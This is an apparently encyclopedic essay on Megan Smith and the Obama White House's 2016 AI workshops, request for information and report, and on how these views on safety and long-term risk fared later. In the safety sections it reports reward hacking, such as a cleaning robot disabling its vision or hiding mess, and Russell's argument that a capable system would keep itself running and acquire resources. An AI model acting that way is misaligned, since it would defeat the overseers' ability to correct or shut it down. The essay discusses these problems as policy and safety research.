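# Megan Smith and the Obama White House's 2016 work on preparing for artificial intelligence

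## Megan Smith, her office and her public views on AI

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, held public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI), asked for written comment, and published a report on AI policy and a plan for federal research. The White House published a further report, on jobs, in December. The office of Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), did much of the staff work. Smith advised the president on technology, data and innovation.

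Smith took bachelor's and master's degrees in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the LaBossiere Podcast's *Megan Smith*, an interview from early 2021, she recalled building equipment in MIT's space systems laboratory that astronauts tested underwater. She spent two years with Apple in Tokyo, worked on early smartphones at the start-up General Magic, and ran PlanetOut, an early internet company for gay and lesbian users. She then joined Google when it had about 1,200 employees. According to an MIT biography, she was a vice-president at Google for eleven years, led new business development and the acquisitions behind Google Earth, Google Maps and Picasa, and managed Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. President Obama named her CTO on 4 September 2014, and she stayed until January 2017. She was the third person in the post, after Aneesh Chopra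 and Todd Park. The job included overseeing the government's information-technology policy and acting as its link to Silicon Valley, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Former Google executive Megan Smith named new US chief technology officer* (2014).

### The office and the subcommittee

Congress created OSTP in 1976. The physicist John Holdren directed it during Smith's tenure and also managed the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate science and technology policy. Smith's office was part of OSTP, but she, like Holdren, held the title of Assistant to the President.

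The White House web page *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, from Smith's time, divides the office's work into public policy, the government's technical capacity and the country's technical capacity. It lists eight policy topics, including "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", patents and radio spectrum. Under its mission statement, the office was to promote technology and also "anticipate and guard against the consequences that can accompany new discoveries and technologies".

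Smith's main idea for how to do this was to add technologists to policy meetings, alongside the lawyers and economists already there. She called this "TQ", for tech quotient. As she left office, she told Axios in *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer* that government was full of people who knew their subjects but, outside places such as NASA, had lacked "a principal-level technologist in each of the rooms". The Tech Policy Task Force grew out of that thinking and brought White House technologists together with members of the other policy councils. *Exit Memo*, Holdren and Smith's (2017) joint account of OSTP's record, named the AI initiative and its report among the policies that came out of the task force.

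A report covering the whole government needed a body with reach beyond the White House, and in May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) chartered its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee). The council's October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor, the National Science Foundation, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven offices of the president's own staff. Members had to follow the state of the art inside and outside government, watch for technical milestones, share good practice and consult on research priorities. When the White House announced the subcommittee, it also gave it the job of increasing the use of AI in public services before the administration ended, for instance through pilot projects.

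The October report distinguished narrow AI from General AI. Narrow AI "addresses specific application areas", such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI is "a notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The National Science and Technology Council explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods on top of a shared toolkit, so nobody could extend one narrow solution into general competence. That was a fair description of the field in 2016, but it fits present systems poorly, since a single model now translates, writes software and interprets images.

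### Who did what

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of Smith's deputies, announced the initiative in early May 2016, in a text that appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He promised four public workshops, a report later in the year, and a first meeting of the AI subcommittee the following week. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was its executive secretary. Smith held no office on the subcommittee, but two of its three officers worked for her. Holdren chaired the parent council.

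The October report opens with a letter, dated 12 October 2016, that Holdren and Smith both signed. According to the letter, the AI subcommittee developed the report, the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed to its contents, and OSTP led the public outreach. By signing, Smith publicly endorsed the document, including the letter's forecast that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years, but her signature is not evidence that she wrote any of it.

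Smith spread the credit in much the same way. She told Axios that Obama "pushed hard that we have this conversation" and that Felten and Lyons had led the workshops, which she called "town halls". In the same interview another deputy, Alexander Macgillivray, counted "kickstarting the AI strategy" among his own accomplishments. He also listed creating the task force as his work, so his claim fits the exit memo's description of that group. Macgillivray was a Twitter lawyer appointed on the same day as Smith, according to TechZone360's *Two Big Tech Names Are Headed to the White House* (2014).

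The initiative seems to have begun with Macgillivray and the task force, passed to Felten and Lyons to run, and reached Smith and Holdren for signature. Neither the October report nor the two exit accounts identify a passage that Smith drafted, a recommendation that she fought for or against, or her opinion at the time on the report's judgement about long-term risk. She was responsible for the office in which much of this happened, but attributing a particular line of the report to her would be a guess.

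The CTO's office continued under President Biden. In *Remarks of Alexander Macgillivray at the State of the Net Conference*, Macgillivray (2023) said that he now led the office and that Biden had left the post of CTO vacant. He named AI, privacy and broadband access as three subjects on which his staff were doing a lot of work.

### Who gets to build AI

When Smith gave her own views on AI, she usually talked about the people who make it. In June 2016 she spoke at "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", a partner event of that year's Global Entrepreneurship Summit. She noted that government already used AI for tasks from planning space missions to forecasting job growth. According to the summary of the talk in Stanford Engineering's *Megan Smith*, the larger challenge was to bring "humanity's greatest talent" to bear on the development and direction of AI.

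In her exit interview, Smith said the workshops had persuaded her that data science should extend beyond NASA and self-driving cars to "more intractable problems like ones faced by HUD and Labor", the federal departments for housing and employment. Years later she made the point again on the LaBossiere Podcast, where she called school lunch as much a big-data problem as the self-driving car. She thought a narrow group of builders would tend to pick the problems it knows.

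She also argued that diverse teams perform better. "Diverse teams just do better work," she told an audience while she was CTO, according to MeriTalk. She told Axios that "all of the research shows" such teams make better decisions. She was speaking of teams in general, and the October report was more guarded about AI in particular. It found some research on how a lack of diversity among developers shapes the design of AI systems and their effects on society, but judged that this work lagged behind other research on the AI workforce and called for more.

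The report did treat the shortage itself as established. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates in the United States, down from a peak of 37 percent in 1984. They were 13.7 percent of participants at the 2015 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), one of the largest meetings for AI research. The National Science and Technology Council also cited an analysis of 78,768 engineering job advertisements by Textio, a company that applies AI to the wording of recruitment texts. Advertisements for software engineers in machine intelligence scored more than twice as high for bias in favour of men as those in any other sector. African Americans and Hispanics were severely underrepresented too, according to the report, but its passage on diversity gave no figures for them. The available figures are all indirect measures, because consistent demographic data on the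 AI workforce did not exist.

The report proposed a modest response to these figures. It called the inclusion of people from diverse backgrounds one of the "most critical and high-priority challenges" for computer science and AI. In Recommendation 14, it called for the AI subcommittee and the government's committees on computing research and science education to begin a study of the AI workforce "pipeline". The study was to lead to actions that would increase the workforce's size, quality and diversity. The recommendation set no target, budget or deadline.

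Smith may well have influenced this passage, which closely matches what she said elsewhere. But the subcommittee could also have arrived at it without her influence. Many of the people who answered OSTP's request for information (RFI), its formal call for public comment, had raised the same issue, and speakers had covered it at length in the workshops. The report cites both the RFI responses and the workshops.

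Her part is clearer in two programmes that the 2016 effort drew on. The Shorenstein Center's biography of Smith names her as a co-creator of Computer Science for All and TechHire. Computer Science for All was Obama's initiative to teach the subject to every American pupil from kindergarten through high school. The October report described AI education as part of the initiative and said that pupils should become "creators, not just consumers, in the digital economy". It also said that citizens should understand data well enough to take part in policy debates, which is close to Smith's wish for more people to have a say in the direction of AI. In January 2017 Holdren and Smith wrote that 14 states had taken action, and that the initiative still needed more federal money, more trained teachers and better materials.

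TechHire promoted short courses for adults, such as coding boot camps, as a way into technology jobs. In his May 2016 announcement, Felten argued that AI would make such programmes more important because it would create some jobs and phase out others. By the time Smith left office, TechHire had reached 70 communities, with people graduating in places such as Eastern Kentucky and Anchorage, Alaska. According to the exit memo, more than 1,500 employers were hiring from the new short-course programmes. These figures measure how far TechHire spread, but they don't measure how many graduates found lasting work or did work related to AI.

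The remedy does not match the problem. The October report divided the AI workforce into researchers, specialists who adapt AI methods to an application, and a much larger group of users. A boot camp can prepare someone to be a user and perhaps, with experience, a specialist. Research requires a strong background in statistics, mathematical logic and information theory, so the 13.7 percent figure at NIPS would move only after years of change in schools and universities. Computer Science for All, the programme for which Holdren and Smith were still seeking funds, was aimed at those longer-term changes.

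### After the White House

After leaving government, Smith founded shift7 with Puneet Kaur Ahira. The company, named after the keystroke for an ampersand, works mostly through partnerships. Its method, which Smith calls "scout and scale", is to look for people who already have a working solution to a social or environmental problem and connect them with money and allies, roughly as venture capitalists do with start-ups. She had tried this in 2015 at the first United Nations Solutions Summit, which drew 800 submissions from 131 countries. One project she remembered from the summit applied machine learning to whale sounds in the hope of understanding them.

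Smith's public remarks kept to the theme of inclusion. In Nextgov's *What Inclusivity Really Means* (2018), she urged leaders to move inclusion "from a top-20 to top-three priority". At a conference in Ontario the same year, a robot and its creator praised AI on the opening day. The next day, according to a paraphrase in IT Business (2018), Smith told the audience that the industry should move in the opposite direction. She cited science education, start-ups that had helped their communities, and women who had contributed to the field, which suggests she was asking the industry to put people first more than objecting to AI.

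She also became an adviser to the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to study and oppose bias in AI. Smith told the story behind the group on the LaBossiere Podcast. As a student at MIT, Buolamwini was working with face-recognition software that could not detect her face, but it detected a friend's face at once on the same camera. Buolamwini has darker skin, and Smith said the developers had built the product for "a subset of humanity". Smith found this especially dangerous because police use such software for surveillance.

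Smith gave two causes for failures like this. One was that teams lack experience of the lives their products affect. The first version of Apple's health software, she said, had no features for women's reproductive health. The other was skewed data. Medical records come mainly from North Atlantic countries, and researchers have tested most medicines far less on women than on men, and hardly at all on children. A system that learns from such records will serve some patients better than others even if its developers mean well, as Smith thought most did. She described the usual fault as a kind of blindness and raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for engineers.

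The two causes call for different remedies, and the one she favours, broader teams, deals directly only with the first. A mixed team is more likely to notice that a dataset leaves people out, but someone still has to collect the missing data. Another of her examples, Kodak film, complicates the case further because pressure from paying customers, rather than concern for the people photographed, led to the correction. Kodak had tuned its film chemistry to light skin, so darker faces lost detail in photographs. The company corrected this, she said, after chocolate and furniture makers complained about their advertising pictures.

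Smith has said little about catastrophic risk, but she discussed it at a conference in California on 14 November 2017, ten months after she left office. She said that the "robot apocalypse" Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned of "could happen". Fortune (2017) reported that she hoped to avoid it by bringing more people into the work and thinking hard about "what values we want". Ahira, who was on stage with her, said that about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were coding all of the world's AI. Smith worried about what machines would learn from human conduct, "because we do some bad things". She called for a discussion of weaponized AI and of what control people could place on it, but added, "Even then we might not be able to." She said of Musk and Hawking that "maybe they're right, maybe they're not. But let's at least try."

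These remarks go further than the letter she had signed a year earlier, which referred to managing the technology's "risks and challenges" and did not mention catastrophe. But they are brief, and she expressed her doubt about control in connection with weapons, so it is weak evidence of a considered view on whether an advanced system might escape its operators. Her remedy also addresses only part of the problem that worried Musk. Wider participation can help decide whose values an AI system should follow. Getting a powerful system to follow any chosen values is a separate technical problem, which researchers call value alignment, and even a perfectly representative team could fail to solve it.

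She briefly returned to the subject on the podcast in 2021, saying that Mary Shelley had warned of Frankenstein and asking of AI whether "we raise the monster or not". She did not pursue the question, moving on to Dickens and the hidden workers who clean up the internet. No later statement by her on loss of control has been found, and her 2017 answer predates the systems that have since made the question pressing.

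## How the White House gathered advice, and what it heard about safety

Felten announced the initiative on 3 May 2016. In the text that Robohub carried, he wrote that AI could help doctors find patterns in medical data and could make driving safer. But he added that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways", and that people were increasingly relying on them to advise on decisions and run machinery. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took the workshops as a sign that AI had become a prominent topic. OSTP held the last workshop a little over nine weeks after Felten's announcement.

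### Five workshops

The White House first listed four workshops, in Seattle, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., as Inside Privacy (2016) reported the next day. The National Science and Technology Council counted five in its October report because it included the 23 June event at Stanford, where Smith gave the keynote.

| Date and place | Subject | Co-hosts, with OSTP |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May, Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
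| 7 June, Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June, Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June, Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July, New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

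More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Government staff also went to separate meetings that the co-hosts arranged around each workshop.

In Seattle, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with General AI later, so people should work on jobs and privacy now. Many speakers made similar arguments, according to Conn (2016) in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. In reply to an audience question, Etzioni acknowledged that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, added that learning systems often fail differently from people, which makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

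The Washington workshop was mostly about useful applications, but some of the problems speakers described bear on safety. Stephen Smith's team was designing traffic lights that anticipate traffic, and the team forgot about pedestrians in an early version. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, told Conn afterwards that volunteer bird watchers go where they expect birds and police patrol where they expect criminals, so both groups collect biased data. He thought algorithms could correct for this unless the bias was extreme.

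At Stanford, 15 speakers addressed more than 300 people over four hours. Smith previewed OSTP's RFI in her keynote and asked how the government could bring "everyone into this conversation", according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016). The New York workshop covered inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics over the next five to ten years. Speakers in New York, Seattle and Washington wanted AI-based decisions to be fair and someone to be accountable for them.

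### The request for information

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June and accepted replies until 22 July. People could reply by web form, or by fax or letter to Terah Lyons, and OSTP would not consider replies over 2,000 words. The request listed eleven topics, the first four of which matched the themes of the original workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. The others included research gaps, scientific training, data sets and incentive prizes, and the last was for anything else OSTP ought to consider.

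The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) received 161 responses to its request for information. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September and said they came from individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organisations and industry. The full collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is very uneven. The first entries include a truck driver's warning about automation, a question about whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and the one-line instruction "Use Clarke's three laws!" (the writer probably meant Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics). The collection also includes detailed submissions from Google, Boeing and a civil rights coalition of more than 200 organisations. The 161 responses are a poor guide to public opinion because people chose whether to write in and some submissions came from the same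 person. One person sent three of the first seven entries, and a student's comment appears twice.

The National Science and Technology Council reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those for motor vehicles. Organisations with very different outlooks took this position. The Software & Information Industry Association wrote that discrimination law already applied to AI. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted government to step in only when harm became a realistic prospect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, also recommended against broad intervention.

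But the consensus had exceptions. One individual asked for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain. AAAI, the main scientific society in the field, suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee those decisions. It gave the example of high-speed financial trading, where it said an "arms race" for speed had already begun.

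Some respondents who agreed about regulation still disagreed sharply about long-term risk. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, according to the excerpts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It said AI works within limits that people set, so the danger to watch was human error or malice. The Niskanen Center objected instead that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not speak as though it were known.

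Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, in effect answered the first objection with an argument that doesn't depend on sentience. His concern was that a system may pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended. He borrowed the argument from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome can be very bad even though the system did exactly what its designers specified. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it finish its task. Soares compared the difficulty to writing a tax code that reliably has good effects, which is hard even when the people subject to it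 have some goodwill and common sense.

This answers the Chamber well but the Niskanen Center only partly. Soares gave no probability of disaster and accepted that experts disagreed widely about when machines would surpass people. He argued that useful research could start anyway. He wanted work on objectives that capture what operators intend, on systems that pursue those objectives reliably, and on systems that tolerate design mistakes, for instance by giving an AI no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He also warned that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety.

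AAAI's submission falls between these positions. AAAI reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and it did not want "false perceptions of threat" to curtail research. But it also called research on safer and more robust methods urgent and asked for funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It held both views because it regarded losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. If that is right, methods from aviation or industrial control should carry over. MIRI doubted it. A failing aircraft does not find ways around the constraints people put on it, but Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, wrote that a powerful AI system might find apparently creative ones.

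### Two days at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on the Pittsburgh workshop, reported that many technical leaders believed doubts about safety were the main limit on the use of AI. It gave the example of a self-driving vehicle in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Safety is harder to assure if the vehicle changes its behaviour through learning, and harder still if it must deal with other systems that are also learning. William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, saw "a window of opportunity" to build safety into engineering practice while the field was young, according to Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016).

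Carnegie Mellon University ran a technical workshop on 27 June to prepare for the public workshop the next day. OSTP co-sponsored only the public one. The university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists nine speakers for the first day, including Felten, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei of Google Brain, and Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science. On 28 June, after Felten and Scherlis opened the public workshop, 17 speakers took part in sessions on applications, algorithms, mathematical models, and systems and safety engineering. They came from universities, companies such as Uber and Google, and government bodies including the National Security Council and military and intelligence research agencies.

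An attendee interested in long-term risk took detailed notes on both days. The notes include a warning that they over-represent talk of superintelligence, because the writer selected material about controlling advanced AI and left out much of the more ordinary material. Most talks were about making current systems reliable where failure would be serious, such as in cars and hospitals.

According to these notes, Horvitz told the technical workshop that scientists should engage with concerns about superintelligence, and the subject amused the audience. Mallah argued that even a slight mismatch between a system's values and human values could lead to a very bad outcome. No one asked him about it in the panel that followed. Amodei described the long-term worries as extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best place to begin was safety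 in current systems. Moore was more worried about public reaction. He said AI could soon save many lives, but an accident within a year or two might frighten people enough to freeze research.

The writer was surprised at how few participants took long-term risk seriously. That impression deserves some weight because the writer's sympathies and choice of material both leaned towards concern about it, though it rests partly on conversations with only about a dozen people from outside the organisations concerned with such risks. According to the notes, nobody on a panel about what government should do would call for regulation of AI designs. The speakers preferred that officials work with developers and set standards for certification.

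### What reached the October report

The AI subcommittee had less than twelve weeks between the close of comments on 22 July and the date on the finished report. It cited the written comments when describing opinion on regulation, but for the pages headed "Safety and Control" it relied mainly on the workshops, especially the one in Pittsburgh. The National Science and Technology Council began those pages with a strict test drawn from the workshops' experts: practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can reach justified confidence that it is safe and controllable.

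According to the council, the main obstacle to such confidence is the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where a system has to adapt safely to objects and situations that its designers did not choose or anticipate.

To make this concrete, the council quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had released that June. The paper uses a cleaning robot to introduce five problems. The first is negative side effects. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. This is an example of Russell's argument, with the vase as the variable that the objective omits. The second is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off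 its own vision or cover the mess up.

The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because people have limited time to supervise the robot. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from limited feedback. The fourth is safe exploration. A robot that learns by trying things out should experiment with mopping strategies, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The fifth, robustness to distributional shift, arises when conditions differ from those in training. For example, behaviour learned on a factory floor can be dangerous in an office.

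The council summed up these five problems as the problem of giving machines common sense, and judged that progress was slow. That summary is now more dated than the problems themselves. A current language model can explain why a wet mop should stay away from an outlet, but that ability does not by itself stop a system from exploiting a badly chosen reward.

The paper appealed to people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Google and X, the company formerly called Google X, endorsed it in separate submissions as a guide to building better products, and MIRI recommended it as work that would probably help with more advanced systems too. But the "Safety and Control" pages left out some of the long-term agenda. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had proposed four research topics. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, reached those pages through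 the paper. The pages did not include interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist human interference, or value learning, which means inferring what people want from imperfect evidence.

Moore's contribution is in the report's discussion of fairness, just before the safety pages. He argued that extensive testing was the most effective protection available, because people cannot see clearly how AI algorithms reach their results. He said developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and create specialised tests to rule out each one. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The developers had tested the model, and it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos, but such an average can hide a rare error that does great harm. The council suggested that more testing of how the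 model labelled faces, with people checking some of the results, might have prevented these errors.

The method can only catch failures that somebody has thought to list, which is a serious limit where unforeseen situations arise. According to the attendee's notes, Moore acknowledged in Pittsburgh that the number of possible behaviours makes verification difficult, and he discussed mathematical proof as another approach. Critch's submission called for a more demanding approach than a checklist, in which researchers would adopt the habit of security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

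The council's October report lists Moore and Amodei as speakers at the workshop on safety and control, but Carnegie Mellon University lists them only for the preparatory technical day, which OSTP did not sponsor. The subcommittee seems to have treated the two days as one event, which is reasonable because the organisers had planned to present the technical day's results at the public workshop.

Safety engineering was the last idea the report took from Pittsburgh. Builders of aircraft, power plants and bridges have long experience of verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). They also know how to assemble a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The National Science and Technology Council described engineering fields as developing in three stages: a craft that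 depends on intuition, commercial production with accepted rules of thumb, and a mature profession with established theory. It thought machine learning could still be "as much art as science".

Borrowing from the older fields is harder than this history suggests, because a safety case for a learning system needs evidence about behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Soares pointed out in his submission that many techniques for verifying conventional software cannot be applied to modern machine learning, so he wanted the two research communities to collaborate more closely.

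Recommendation 19 was that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies should "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". This was similar to AAAI's request, but weaker. AAAI had asked for someone to create the discipline and fund its research, while the recommendation assigned no task to any federal agency and left research priorities to the companion plan.

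## What the reports said about General AI and long-term risk

The October report's pages on safety dealt with everyday machines such as cleaning robots. About a page near the front covered whether government should worry about machines more capable than people, the question that had divided participants in Pittsburgh.

The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would achieve General AI "for at least decades". Researchers had tried for many years to reach it by extending narrow systems and had made little progress.

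The council then described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which might in turn design a better one, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. In that scenario, people could lose control of critical systems and, at worst, become extinct. The council added in a footnote that such explosive growth might be impossible, and that machine intelligence could keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level. It also said that many researchers expected intelligent systems to serve as assistants and teammates.

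The committee concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. It therefore said the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and to fund research on later capabilities and how to manage them. The committee thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but not to make it the main driver of policy.

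### Would the policies really be the same?

The committee was right about measures that are worth their cost whether or not the danger is likely. Monitoring the field, hiring technical experts and studying how to make systems safer all help with self-driving cars and medical software, and they would help with more powerful systems too. Officials could approve a budget for these measures without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible or how soon it might arrive.

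The claim is weaker for a measure that costs something now and helps only if the fears are justified. Suppose the measure costs *C*, would prevent a loss of *B*, and the chance that the fears are justified is *p*. The measure is worth taking when *p* × *B* exceeds *C*, so the decision depends on *p*, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. If *B* is as large as human extinction, even a small *p* may be enough. The committee did not estimate *C*, *B* or *p*.

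Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough to finish preparing. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI had made this point about research in his reply to OSTP's RFI, which MIRI excerpted. He wanted public funding for systems that learn what their users value, so that researchers could start early instead of reacting to serious problems afterwards. The committee's call for long-term research partly met this concern. But laws and regulators also take years to set up, so leaving them for later is reasonable if General AI is decades away, but much less so if it is closer.

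Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, proposed in 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the measures in another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months. Neither bill was law in early December. An approval rule delays every developer it covers, including those whose models are harmless, so its value depends heavily on how dangerous one expects advanced models to be. The rule could be useful even without superintelligence, since a reviewer might also stop a model that makes cyberattacks easier.

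Nobody in 2016 could have written a good approval test for systems that did not exist, but the committee could still have asked what the government would need to have ready and how long that would take. The committee conceded that some policies would differ when it wrote "almost exactly", but it did not name them.

The advice to practise on smaller risks also assumes that the later problem resembles the present ones, as AAAI thought it did. Critch, the MIRI researcher, accepted that building a system and seeing what happens is often the fastest method in machine learning today, but he thought it was the wrong approach to a super-intelligent machine. He wanted a theory that people could use to reason about such a machine before switching it on, even for tests. Work on current security and privacy problems would not necessarily produce such a theory.

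### The forecasts

Holdren and Smith were more precise about the timing than the committee. They wrote in their letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, a period that ends in October 2036.

Other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with its view that General AI was very unlikely by 2036. The National Science and Technology Council noted that expert estimates for General AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 80 percent of AI researchers expected human-level General AI eventually, and half gave it at least a 50 percent chance by 2040. A researcher in that half could call it very unlikely by 2036 only by placing most of that probability between 2036 and 2040.

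The survey is not strong evidence. The council called the predictions "highly uncertain", and Müller and Bostrom had combined responses from several groups, including attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, who were probably more optimistic than most of the field.

The council discounted early dates mainly because of the record of past forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put General AI within the next 20 years. Another review, covering technology in general, found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. This record is an equally good reason to distrust both confident early dates and the forecast that General AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

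Ten of the 20 years have now passed, and forecasts still differ widely. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the October report's General AI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported that his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. Both men know the technology well and have a commercial interest in high expectations.

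The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from an outside panel. The median expert chose 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, chose 2047. But they were forecasting when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a harder achievement than General AI, and they were assuming that this would happen this century. They might well expect General AI sooner. The letter's forecast could still prove correct, but "very unlikely" no longer describes the range of informed opinion about 2036.

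### Milestones and monitoring

If long forecasts are unreliable, officials can watch for signs instead. During the workshops and meetings, government staff asked researchers how they would recognise that General AI was approaching. The answers were of three kinds:

- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually take on wider and less structured work. The example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
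- **Unified methods.** AI then relied on separate techniques for separate problems. A milestone would be one method that covered a domain which had previously needed several.
- **Specific technical problems.** The one researchers cited most was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or how to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

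Current language models have made much progress on the second and third milestones. One general method now handles text, images and software, and a single model can translate between many languages and write verse in them. The housecleaning robot is harder because it also requires physical skill in cluttered rooms. The list was more useful for noticing progress than for predicting when General AI would arrive, because passing a milestone does not show how much progress is still needed.

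Under Recommendation 10, the AI subcommittee would monitor developments, update the list of milestones, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 was for industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expected to reach soon.

Universities and companies published most basic research in 2016, but the National Science and Technology Council warned that competition could push companies towards secrecy and make monitoring harder. Recommendation 12 still depended on companies' goodwill. None of the three recommendations set out what anyone should do after a milestone was reached.

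Later administrations carried out parts of this. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still assigns the subcommittee to watch for "important technology milestones", in almost the same words as in 2016. The duty outlasted two changes of president, though the assignment alone doesn't show what the subcommittee reported or whether anyone acted on it. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is the kind of monitoring of other countries' AI that Recommendation 11 called for.

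Recommendation 12 had legal force for a while under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained very powerful models, describe how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and share the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold was cruder than the researchers' milestones but easier to apply, because a company can estimate the computing power before anyone knows what the model can do.

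The Trump administration has since preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) credited him with inaugurating an era of super intelligence. In 2016 officials had used "super-intelligent" for a speculative machine that they said should have little influence on policy, and the new name is not evidence that such a machine exists.

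### The research plan

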